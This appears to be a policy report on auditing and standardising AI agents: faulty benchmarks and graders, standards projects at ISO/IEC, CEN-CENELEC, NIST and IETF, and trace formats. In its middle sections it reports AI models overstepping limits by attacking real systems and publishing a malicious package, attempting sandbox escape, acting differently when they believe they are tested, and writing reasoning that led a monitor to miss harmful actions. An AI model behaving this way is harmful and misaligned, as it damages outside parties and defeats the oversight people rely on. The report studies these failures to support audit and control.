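Many benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method, contain tasks that nobody could complete as written, or graders that reject correct answers. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent to check 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent found major faults in 25.7% of all tasks, 20.6% of agent tasks and 42.2% of safety tasks. Removing the flagged tasks changed the ranking of models and raised average scores on two well-known agent benchmarks by 9.9% and 9.6%.

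These faults matter for any pass mark. If 20.6% of the tasks in a standard test were impossible, a perfect agent would score 79.4%, and no agent could meet a 90% requirement. The true share is probably lower, because human reviewers fully confirmed only 73% of a sample of 56 major faults, though they confirmed 91% at least in part. Some faults also let wrong answers pass.

Companies have also found flaws in benchmarks they relied on. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, in February 2026 after finding material faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems it audited. In July it estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, which it had recommended, were broken, according to Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*.

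The software that runs a test can be wrong even when the tasks are sound. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) examined a public comparison of agents on airline customer service. A general-purpose agent scored 13 points lower than one built for the benchmark. The grader ran only when a conversation ended in a particular way, and the general-purpose agent often ended its conversations differently. As a result, the software graded only 51% of that agent's runs and recorded the rest as failures. When Liu graded the missing runs by the benchmark's own rule, the two agents tied.

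The stored histories were unreliable too. The grader worked out the correct result by carrying out the correct actions itself, and in 68% of 2,334 records the software listed some of the grader's actions as the agent's. In 58 records, the agent had made no tool calls but the history showed the complete correct sequence, so an auditor would have credited the agent with work it never did.

A test-method standard could require checks that catch many of these errors. Vrdoljak and colleagues accept a coding task only if a known correct solution gets full marks and an unchanged program gets zero. For some tasks, they also confirm that the grader accepts a different valid solution and rejects a cheat. Liu proposes reporting the share of runs graded, labelling who performed each recorded action, and publishing the effect of every change to the grader. These requirements are precise enough to audit.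 The committee should keep the tasks out of the standard, because correcting one would otherwise require a new ballot. The leaderboard's maintainers confirmed Liu's findings and posted warnings in about five weeks.

### When a test differs from real use

Even a sound test may not show how an agent behaves outside it. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it.

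Anthropic's pre-release tests of its models did not predict misconduct this severe. It had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Afterwards it built a simulated version and ran it 150 times. Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. In every harmful run, the model treated the situation as fake in some way in its written reasoning.

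The 82% is hard to apply to real use because the model correctly judged that it was in a simulation, and the program running the test was actively trying to provoke bad behaviour. Models can behave differently when they think they are being tested. Test results will understate the risk from a model that behaves better under observation and overstate the risk from one that treats a simulation as harmless.

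Testers can narrow the gap between tests and real use by using real past cases and by watching the agent after release. Records help because they cover what actually happened. Anthropic searched about 481 million stored transcripts and found the same four incidents, but no others as severe. Its earlier, narrower search had missed one of the four. A standard could require the supplier to list the known differences between its test and real use, and to search its logs for failures that the test missed. It could not require a test that represents all real use, because nobody yet knows how to build one. Anthropic calls this an open research problem.

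### Written reasoning as evidence

The reasoning that many agents write out before they act is not a full account of what drove the action, though readers can easily mistake it for one.

In July 2026, Anthropic reported that its models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated, which they had repeatedly stated in their reasoning. To check this, its researchers restarted Claude Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks it relied too heavily on the model's own statements.

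The researchers then tested how the reasoning affected a monitor, a second AI system that looks for dangerous conduct. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions in the Mythos 5 transcript when the reasoning was included, and about 50% when the researchers removed it and left the instructions, tool calls and results. Because the model repeatedly stated in its reasoning that nothing was real, the monitor also treated the situation as unreal.

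Deleting the reasoning would not work in every case. In another of the incidents, the monitor would probably have missed the attack if the model had not written about the harm it had caused. These results come from single transcripts, so they show that both kinds of error occur, but not how often.

A standard could require the log to store an agent's reasoning separately from its actions and to label the reasoning as the agent's own account. It could also require monitors to examine each run with and without the reasoning. An auditor could then confirm, for example, that the recruitment agent wrote that it had ranked an applicant 212th for lack of experience, but would need a separate experiment to test whether that was the real reason.

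### Changes after the assessment

Changing an agent's language model can greatly change its test results. In one simulated exercise, Anthropic measured harmful actions in 82% of runs with Claude Mythos 5, 33% with Claude Mythos 5.1 and 12% with Claude Sonnet 5. Models also rank differently on different tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took a severely harmful action in 27% of runs of that exercise, far less often than Mythos 5, but in another test it tried to break out of its restricted environment in 70% of runs, compared with 59% for Mythos 5. A supplier that repeated only one of these tests after changing models could miss a serious deterioration on the other.

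Smaller changes can affect an agent's behaviour too. Rabanser and colleagues reworded instructions without changing their meaning and found that many models' success rates fell. An employer that rewrites its instructions to the recruitment agent could therefore affect the ranking without touching the supplier's software. The agent's tools and memory can also change, sometimes without anyone deciding to change them.

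One remedy is to fix the version and repeat the tests after specified changes. This works well for models and tools, which somebody has to replace on purpose, although a supplier that rents its model needs the model maker to announce changes. It is also expensive, since a supplier that changed its model 12 times a year and tested each one with 3,000 runs would need 36,000 runs a year. Changes to memory are harder to handle this way, because an agent that saves notes after every vacancy would need a new test before each one. A standard could limit what the agent may save, or require tests with several memories, but it could not cover every combination. Rabanser and colleagues also recommend repeating tests over time even when the agent stays the same, since the databases and services around it will change.

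### Responsibility split among companies

At least four parties can affect the recruitment agent's conduct: the company that made the language model, the supplier that built the agent, the employer that uses it and the owners of the tools it calls. None of them sees everything. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* gives HubSpot's Breeze as a real example. The agents run on OpenAI's models, which HubSpot's customers can't inspect. HubSpot supplies the platform but can't anticipate every use, since its business customers configure the agents and decide which actions need approval.

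Developers publish little that would help others. At the end of 2025, 25 of the 30 agents in the Index had no published internal safety results, and 23 had no public information on outside testing. Only four had a system card (a document describing a product's tests and risks) for the agent itself and not just its underlying model. Companies may have run tests without publishing the results. The Index's researchers gave every company four weeks to correct its entry, but only four of the 30 made substantive comments.

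Nearly all the agents in the Index depend on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so good tests of a few models would help most of the market. But those tests cannot replace tests of the whole agent. Leon Staufer, the Index's lead author, explains in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* that safety-critical behaviours also come from an agent's planning, tools, memory and policies.

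A committee could require each company to test and document the part it controls, the supplier to test the assembled agent, and the employer to test its own configuration. This would settle who must produce which evidence, provided that contracts or the law make the model maker and the tool owners cooperate.

### Requirements that leave good behaviour undefined

A standard can restrict what a ranking agent does without defining a good ranking. It can set permissions, stopping conditions, rules for reporting tests, and events that trigger a retest. The table gives examples for the recruitment agent, with invented figures.

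| Subject | Possible requirement | How an auditor could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | The mail server refuses any rejection that a named person has not approved | Try to send 100 unapproved rejections, both through the agent and directly |
| Stopping | The agent starts no tool call more than one second after a stop command | Stop 50 runs at different points and inspect the outside systems' records |
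| Test reporting | The report gives the version, the number of runs, the share graded and the results for each task | Recount the results from the stored runs |
| Retesting | The supplier repeats the tests before using a new model, tool or ranking vendor | Compare the dates of changes with the dates of tests |

Permissions are the most powerful of these because software outside the model can enforce them. If the mail server refuses to send unapproved rejections, it doesn't matter whether the agent asks for approval consistently, takes the situation for a test or gives honest reasons. The server's rule also stays the same when the language model is replaced. Permissions therefore remove most of the obstacles for the actions they cover. Someone still has to check that the restrictions work, since Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been cut off from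 the internet as intended.

An agent's permissions cannot allow fair rankings while blocking unfair ones, because the agent needs the same access to rank an applicant 212th as 12th.

Stopping rules are easy to check when a person gives the command. The Index found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents, but none for four that act autonomously. Some business platforms only let customers stop all their agents at once. Automatic stopping is less certain because a program has to recognise when something has gone wrong. Anthropic has a filter that blocks dangerous actions and asks the user what to do after three blocks in a row. On the transcripts of three incidents, it would have blocked 66%, 55% and 7% of the actions. The last figure may be low because that attack looked like an ordinary exercise. An auditor could verify that the agent stops after three blocks, but not that the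 filter would block the right actions.

Reporting rules and retests deal with much of the trouble caused by variation, faulty graders and new versions, but they don't establish what result is good enough. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent moves from a trial to real use, with higher minimums for agents that act without human review. Aviation similarly has a target of no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. The researchers warn that companies can tune an agent to meet such scores, and that a consistent agent can still pursue the wrong goal.

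### Safety cases and UL 4600

UL 4600, an American consensus standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, has required companies to write a safety case since its first edition in 2020. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. The standard lists hazards and other topics that the argument must address, but it does not prescribe road tests or a pass mark. Someone independent must assess the case, and once the product is in use, the company must track measurements that could show its assumptions were wrong.

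For the recruitment agent, one claim might be that no rejection goes out without a person's informed approval. The supplier could support "approval" with tests of the mail server, but would need other evidence for "informed", such as records of how long managers spent on each applicant. This would make a gap between the claim and the evidence easier to see than a list of test scores would. The supplier would also have to explain why its test applications resembled real ones and which changes would make the argument out of date.

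Requiring a safety case suits agents because the committee does not have to foresee every use. It also gives the supplier a reason to obtain evidence from the model maker and the ranking vendor, since the argument would be incomplete without it. But two assessors could agree that a safety case covers every required topic and still disagree about whether its evidence is convincing. A safety case for Claude Mythos 5 written before the incidents could have cited the pre-release tests in good faith, and an assessor might well have accepted them.

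Safety cases therefore do not solve two of the hardest problems. An assessor still cannot be sure that a test predicts what an agent will do in unfamiliar conditions, and cannot learn from the agent's written reasoning why it made a particular choice. UL 4600's method also does not set a figure for how much unequal treatment of candidates is acceptable.

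## Agent standards now being written, and quicker ways to write them

An expert could draft a rule on delegation records in an afternoon, but a committee needs an open project to put it in. The known projects on agents in SC 42, JTC 21 and IEEE deal mostly with vocabulary and frameworks. Companies and open-source groups have released formats that working agents already use, though these groups are accountable to different people.

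### Projects on agents

SC 42 is adding agent terms to two of its basic documents, ISO/IEC 22989 on AI concepts and ISO/IEC 23053 on systems that use machine learning, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The plan followed an SC 42 meeting in Sydney that ended on 24 October 2025, and both amendments entered the work programme within three days, according to catalogue entries from Serbia's ISS, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology*, and from ISO, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Using Machine Learning (ML)*. The catalogues call each of them only "Amendment 2", so the newsletter and the dates are the only evidence that they concern agents.

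Definitions help auditors somewhat. If ISO/IEC 22989 defined "delegation", two suppliers would find it harder to count the same handoff differently. But a definition doesn't require anyone to record the handoff, and even vocabulary takes a long time to standardize. The European enquiry on the previous amendment to ISO/IEC 22989, a 12-page draft on generative AI, closed on 17 November 2025, and a catalogue entry for the Slovenian edition gives a publication date of 17 March 2027. If the agent amendment finished its enquiry in mid-2027 and then took the same 16 months to reach publication, the definitions would appear in late 2028.

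SC 42's longer plans are tentative. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Strategic Business Plan* (2025) gives one working group 12 months to look at data management for agents' "context", the information available to an agent at each step. This could help an auditor who needs to know how much of an application was available to the model. Another group plans to identify possible projects on AI agents within 36 months, which could mean by September 2028.

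Two other SC 42 projects don't mention agents in their titles but could be more useful for audits. Proposal 26741 would set out how to describe an AI system as the object of a conformity assessment. Voting on it closed on 16 July 2026 (ISO, 2026). For the recruitment agent, such a description could settle whether the assessment covers only the language model or also the harness, the tools and the ranking vendor's agent. The other project, ISO/IEC 42119-8, concerns test methods for generative AI. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) calls it the first international standard of its kind. But the title ETUC gives limits it to systems that take text and return text. Such a test could grade the wording of a rejection email without checking whether the agent was allowed to send it.

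IEEE project 3833 is specifically about agents. According to IEEE's *Proactive AI Agent Working Group*, it will define a framework for agents that take the initiative and interact with people through several channels, such as speech and images. The scope includes evaluation metrics, which might be testable, as well as terminology, architecture and security, but it doesn't list logs or audit records.

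The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, has also started work. Its *Executive summary* (2026) records a new project in May on a benchmark for assessing agents, edited by an expert from the Chinese research institute CAICT. In December 2025, another ITU group told SC 42 about a planned report on trust frameworks (*LS/o on new work item of TR.ltf-AAI*, 2025). ITU's standardisation director, Onoe (2026), wrote in *AI for Good 2026* that agentic AI "is moving very fast" and that standards need to keep up.

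| Project | Subject | Latest known stage | Testable requirements? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989, Amendment 2 | Agent terms | Registered October 2025 | No, vocabulary |
| ISO/IEC 23053, Amendment 2 | Agent concepts in machine-learning systems | First drafting stage in June 2026 | No, concepts |
| ISO/IEC 26741 | Describing any AI system for an assessment | Vote on the proposal closed July 2026 | Possibly, on the description |
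| ISO/IEC 42119-8 | Testing generative AI | Under discussion April 2026 | Test methods, for text output |
| IEEE 3833 | Framework for proactive agents | Working group set up | Possibly, through its metrics |
| ITU F.ACAIA-B | Benchmark for agents | New project May 2026 | Probably test criteria |
| ITU TR.ltf-AAI | Overview of trust frameworks for agents | New project December 2025 | No, a report |

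ISO lists no target dates for the amendment to ISO/IEC 23053 or for 26741, although 26741 is on a 36-month track. The parent committee's published highlights of its May 2026 meeting (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2026) include a new advisory group on the metaverse and a call for contributions on 3D printing, but nothing on agents. The committee did start a survey on future work, which ran until 21 August.

JTC 21 has even less under way on agents. *Digital Society*, CEN and CENELEC's 2026 work programme, mentions only the standards the Commission requested for the AI Act. In July, Portail Qualité counted 35 JTC 21 projects in development, and none of the major ones it lists has "agent" in the title. The requested standards will still apply to agents that are high-risk systems.

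### The pause on new European projects

On 30 September 2025, the Technical Boards of CEN and CENELEC postponed the registration of any new AI project not directly linked to the Commission's request, although they accepted that some of the proposals met a real market need. The pause lasts until the requested standards have been through public enquiry and, according to ETUC, the responsible working group has dealt with the comments.

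The boards had a good reason. Commission representatives told JTC 21 in November 2025 that the delays came largely from a shortage of technical expertise, ETUC reported the following month. One working group was then dealing with more than 400 requests to reconsider parts of the risk management draft. The people best able to write a standard on agents' approval records were probably already behind on other work.

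The pause probably still holds in December 2026. The logging draft was due to go to enquiry on 23 January and went on 28 May. The drafts on bias and datasets were further behind. The working groups still had no complete working draft of either in December 2025, and both were still in development in July. In late October, a newsletter item on CEN-CENELEC's website described the AI Act standards as on the "final stretch" before publication. However, the condition could also be read as applying to each working group separately, which would let a group that has finished its own drafts start something new while the others are still working.

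At least one agent-related project has started despite the pause. The project register of DIN, the German standards body, shows that JTC 21 began a parallel adoption of the ISO/IEC 22989 amendment on 28 October 2025, four weeks after the decision. The boards may have considered terminology to be linked to the request, or adopting SC 42's text may have taken too little effort to matter. The pause covers only work outside the Commission's request, so the Commission could also exempt work on agents by adding it to the request.

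Otherwise, if JTC 21 registered a project on agent records in January 2027 and took the 27 months that ISO/IEC 24970 needed to reach its final draft, it would have its own final draft in April 2029. By then the high-risk requirements would have applied to recruitment agents for 16 months.

### NIST and its zero drafts

NIST can start sooner because it doesn't need a vote of national bodies to open a project. Its AI Agent Standards Initiative has three parts: support for industry-led standards and American leadership in international bodies, support for open-source protocols, and research on the security and identity of agents. NIST launched it on 17 February 2026 with two consultations already open, one on agent security until 9 March and one on agent identity and authorisation until 2 April. It planned to start meetings with particular industries in April.

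These first products contain questions, not requirements. The questions in the paper on identity are the right ones for an auditor, and include how agents could log their actions in a way others can verify and how to tie each action to the person who authorised it. NIST promised guidelines and other results later. Its guidance is normally voluntary, so even a precise text on approval records would bind a supplier only if a contract, a regulator or a later standard adopted it.

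A separate NIST project, begun in 2025, supplies committees with "zero drafts". NIST staff choose a topic, collect comments from the public, write a preliminary text and offer it to a standards body. The early topics were documentation for datasets and models, and the testing of AI systems. The method would also suit agents' logs, which neither topic covers. ANSI, the American member of ISO, could attach a zero draft on approval records to a proposal in SC 42, and the experts would start from a text that outsiders had already criticised.

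A zero draft shortens the drafting, which usually takes far longer than the voting. But it doesn't settle disagreements like the one over timestamps, because a delegation can still object to any figure NIST proposes, and the committee can replace it with "appropriate".

### Protocols and trace formats

Agents from different companies already need common formats to work, whether or not anyone audits them. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to connect agents with tools, and gave it to a foundation under the Linux Foundation in December 2025. When the recruitment agent requests a background check through MCP, its message contains the tool's name, the inputs and an identifier. The reply carries the same identifier, so an auditor with both messages could match the request with its result.

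MCP does not require anyone to keep those messages. Its specification only recommends that software using tools log their use for audit purposes, so a supplier could comply fully with MCP and have no record of any of the 400 checks.

Google released the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which covers delegation, in April 2025 and handed it to the Linux Foundation two months later. The employer's agent would send the ranking vendor's agent a task, which gets an identifier and a status such as "working", "completed" or "failed". If both companies stored the identifier, an auditor could find the same handoff in both logs. But the designers wanted agents to cooperate without revealing their memory, tools or internal workings to each other. That protects trade secrets but also lets the vendor's agent return a ranking without giving any reason for putting the applicant 212th.

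OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for monitoring software, comes closest to a log format. It records a job as a "trace" made up of "spans", one for each operation. Each span has a start time, an end time and a link to the operation that caused it. The project's conventions for generative AI include spans for running an agent and calling a tool. A related web standard, W3C Trace Context, lets one company's system pass the trace's identifier to another's, which could solve much of the matching problem in the recruitment case.

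Engineers designed these traces to find slow or broken software, and some choices that make sense for that purpose are bad for audits. The conventions leave out the text of inputs and outputs unless the user opts in, because the text may be sensitive. Many companies also keep only a sample of traces to save money. If the recruitment supplier kept one trace in ten, with a separate trace for each application, there would be a 90% chance that it hadn't kept the complaining applicant's trace.

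These groups work much faster than committees. MCP's maintainers published four dated versions in the protocol's first 13 months. Such frequent changes can also make more work for auditors. For example, the March 2025 version allowed software to send several requests in one batch, and the June version removed batches. An auditor's program would have had to handle batches even though the feature lasted only three months.

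### Internet drafts, ETSI, certificates and the code of practice

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes technical standards for the internet and accepts individuals as participants. Anyone can post an "Internet-Draft", and several cover agents' identity and audit records. Posting a draft does not imply IETF endorsement, and it expires after six months unless its author renews it. To become an IETF standard, a draft needs broad agreement in a working group and further review, which can take years.

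Some finished IETF work is already useful for agents. RFC 8693, from 2020, lets a digital permission name both a program and the person it acts for, and it can also show a chain of delegation. The employer's mail server could then record that the recruitment agent sent a rejection on behalf of a particular manager, but that record would not show that the manager had read the application.

ETSI, one of the EU's three recognised standards bodies with CEN and CENELEC, published baseline security requirements for AI as a technical specification in 2025 and turned them into a European Standard, EN 304 223, within about a year. The standard requires operators of AI systems to log system and user actions to support investigations. An auditor could check that these logs exist, but the requirement doesn't list the fields needed to record approvals or handoffs. ETSI could work quickly partly because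 it built on a code of practice that the UK government had already written.

Private certification can be quicker still. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, in July 2025. The company updates it every quarter, and certified agents undergo repeated technical tests and a document review. AIUC-1 calls for logs of an agent's actions and outputs that can support investigations, which addresses the applicant's complaint more directly than certifying a management system does. The company also works on insurance for agents. An insurer that accepts weak agents may have to pay for the damage, so it has a reason to be strict, which the auditors in Gujarat lacked under the old system. But it also needs customers, which could make it less strict, and a rejected applicant has no vote on the quarterly updates.

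The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI took about ten months to write. Independent experts chaired the drafting from autumn 2024, roughly a thousand participants commented, and the Commission published the code in July 2025. Companies that sign can use it to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for makers of general-purpose models, though it gives no presumption of conformity. Its safety chapter applies only to the most capable models and includes duties to assess risks and report serious incidents. The code covers the company that makes the language model, not the supplier that builds a recruitment agent on it. An auditor could use it to ask for the model's test results, but not for the 380 approvals.

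| Route | Speed | Who can take part | What an auditor can test on agent records | Legal effect in the EU | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST guidance and zero drafts | Months for a first text | Anyone can comment | Little so far | None alone | NIST, then the committee that takes over a draft |
| MCP, A2A, OpenTelemetry | Weeks to months | Anyone can propose changes | Whether messages follow the format | None alone | Project maintainers |
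| IETF | Days for a draft, often years for a standard | Individuals | Format and identity, once finished | None alone | Working groups and reviewers |
| ETSI | About a year for EN 304 223, from an existing text | Members and national bodies | Whether security logs exist | Presumption only if requested and cited | ETSI's members and national bodies |
| AIUC-1 | Quarterly updates | Those the company consults | Logging controls and test results | None alone | The company |
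| Code of practice | About ten months | Invited stakeholders | Model makers' documents, not agents' logs | Helps signatories show compliance | Commission-led revision |

### From an industry format to an ISO/IEC standard

A format that becomes popular can still be put to an international vote. JTC 1 has long let recognised consortia submit finished specifications through what it called the publicly available specification route. This route leads to a full international standard, although ISO and IEC use the same term for one of their quicker document types. Once approved as a submitter, a consortium sends in its specification and explains how it will maintain it, and the national bodies vote. The adoption process that ISO and IEC introduced in October 2026 works on the same principle.

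OpenDocument, a file format for office documents, shows how long this can take. The consortium OASIS approved it in May 2005, after more than two years of work, and submitted it to JTC 1 on 16 November 2005. The national bodies approved it in May 2006, and ISO and IEC published it as ISO/IEC 26300 on 30 November 2006, just over a year after the submission.

The next major version took far longer. OASIS approved OpenDocument 1.2 in September 2011, but the ISO/IEC edition came out only in June 2015, mainly because OASIS didn't submit the text until 2014. For almost four years, a buyer who asked for the latest ISO/IEC version of OpenDocument would have been asking for an older version than the latest one from OASIS.

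If an agent trace format were submitted in January 2027 and approved as quickly as the original OpenDocument, it would become an international standard in early 2028, soon after the AI Act's requirements start to apply to recruitment agents. If the format changed as often as MCP did in its first year, the ISO/IEC edition would already be several versions behind. This route therefore suits the stable parts of a format, such as identifiers and the link between an operation and its cause, better than a list of everything an agent can do.

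### Who should decide what

Because these groups work at different speeds, they could divide the work. Fast groups would define the format of records, and consensus bodies would decide who must keep which information, for how long and how completely. For example, JTC 21 could decide what an approval record must show and what share of an agent's actions the log must cover. OpenTelemetry's maintainers would choose the field names and could change them without a vote of national bodies.

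This would spare committees a lot of work that they do slowly. It would also keep groups where only engineers take part from setting thresholds. A trade union can submit a formal opinion on how long a manager needs to review an application, but it is unlikely to follow a software project's discussion of field names.

The objection is that whoever designs the format also influences what anyone can audit. If a trace has no standard field for what the approver saw, each supplier would have to add its own, and most won't. The ISO/IEC 24970 draft makes this worse because it requires a log to connect related events only where technically feasible. Vendors that had left a connection out of the common format could then argue that recording it wasn't feasible. A2A's designers have already made a choice that affects auditing, by not requiring agents to disclose their internal workings.

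I find the objection persuasive against letting the format come first, but not against dividing the work.

A committee could list the required information before anyone agrees on field names, and accept any published format that can hold it. OpenTelemetry lets users add their own fields, so a supplier could start recording approvals immediately and switch to a common field name later.

The committee could also test the result instead of the format, by requiring a minimum reconstruction rate on staged runs. A supplier whose format could not record approvals would fail, even if many vendors had agreed on it.

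If a European standard cites a dated version of a trace format, its requirements stay fixed while the format changes. If it cites the latest version instead, the format's maintainers can change a legal benchmark without asking JTC 21 or the Commission. It is safer for the standard itself to specify the required information and for a separate document to explain where each item goes in the format.

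Vendors influence consensus committees too, but dividing the work would at least show which decisions need people other than vendors. *AI Agents Under EU Law* offers a starting point for those decisions. It concludes that a provider's basic task is to inventory all of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected persons. Protocol designers have practical reasons to cover the actions, data and systems, because agents don't work without them. An agent can run without a record of which applicant each step affected, so a consensus standard would have to require that record.
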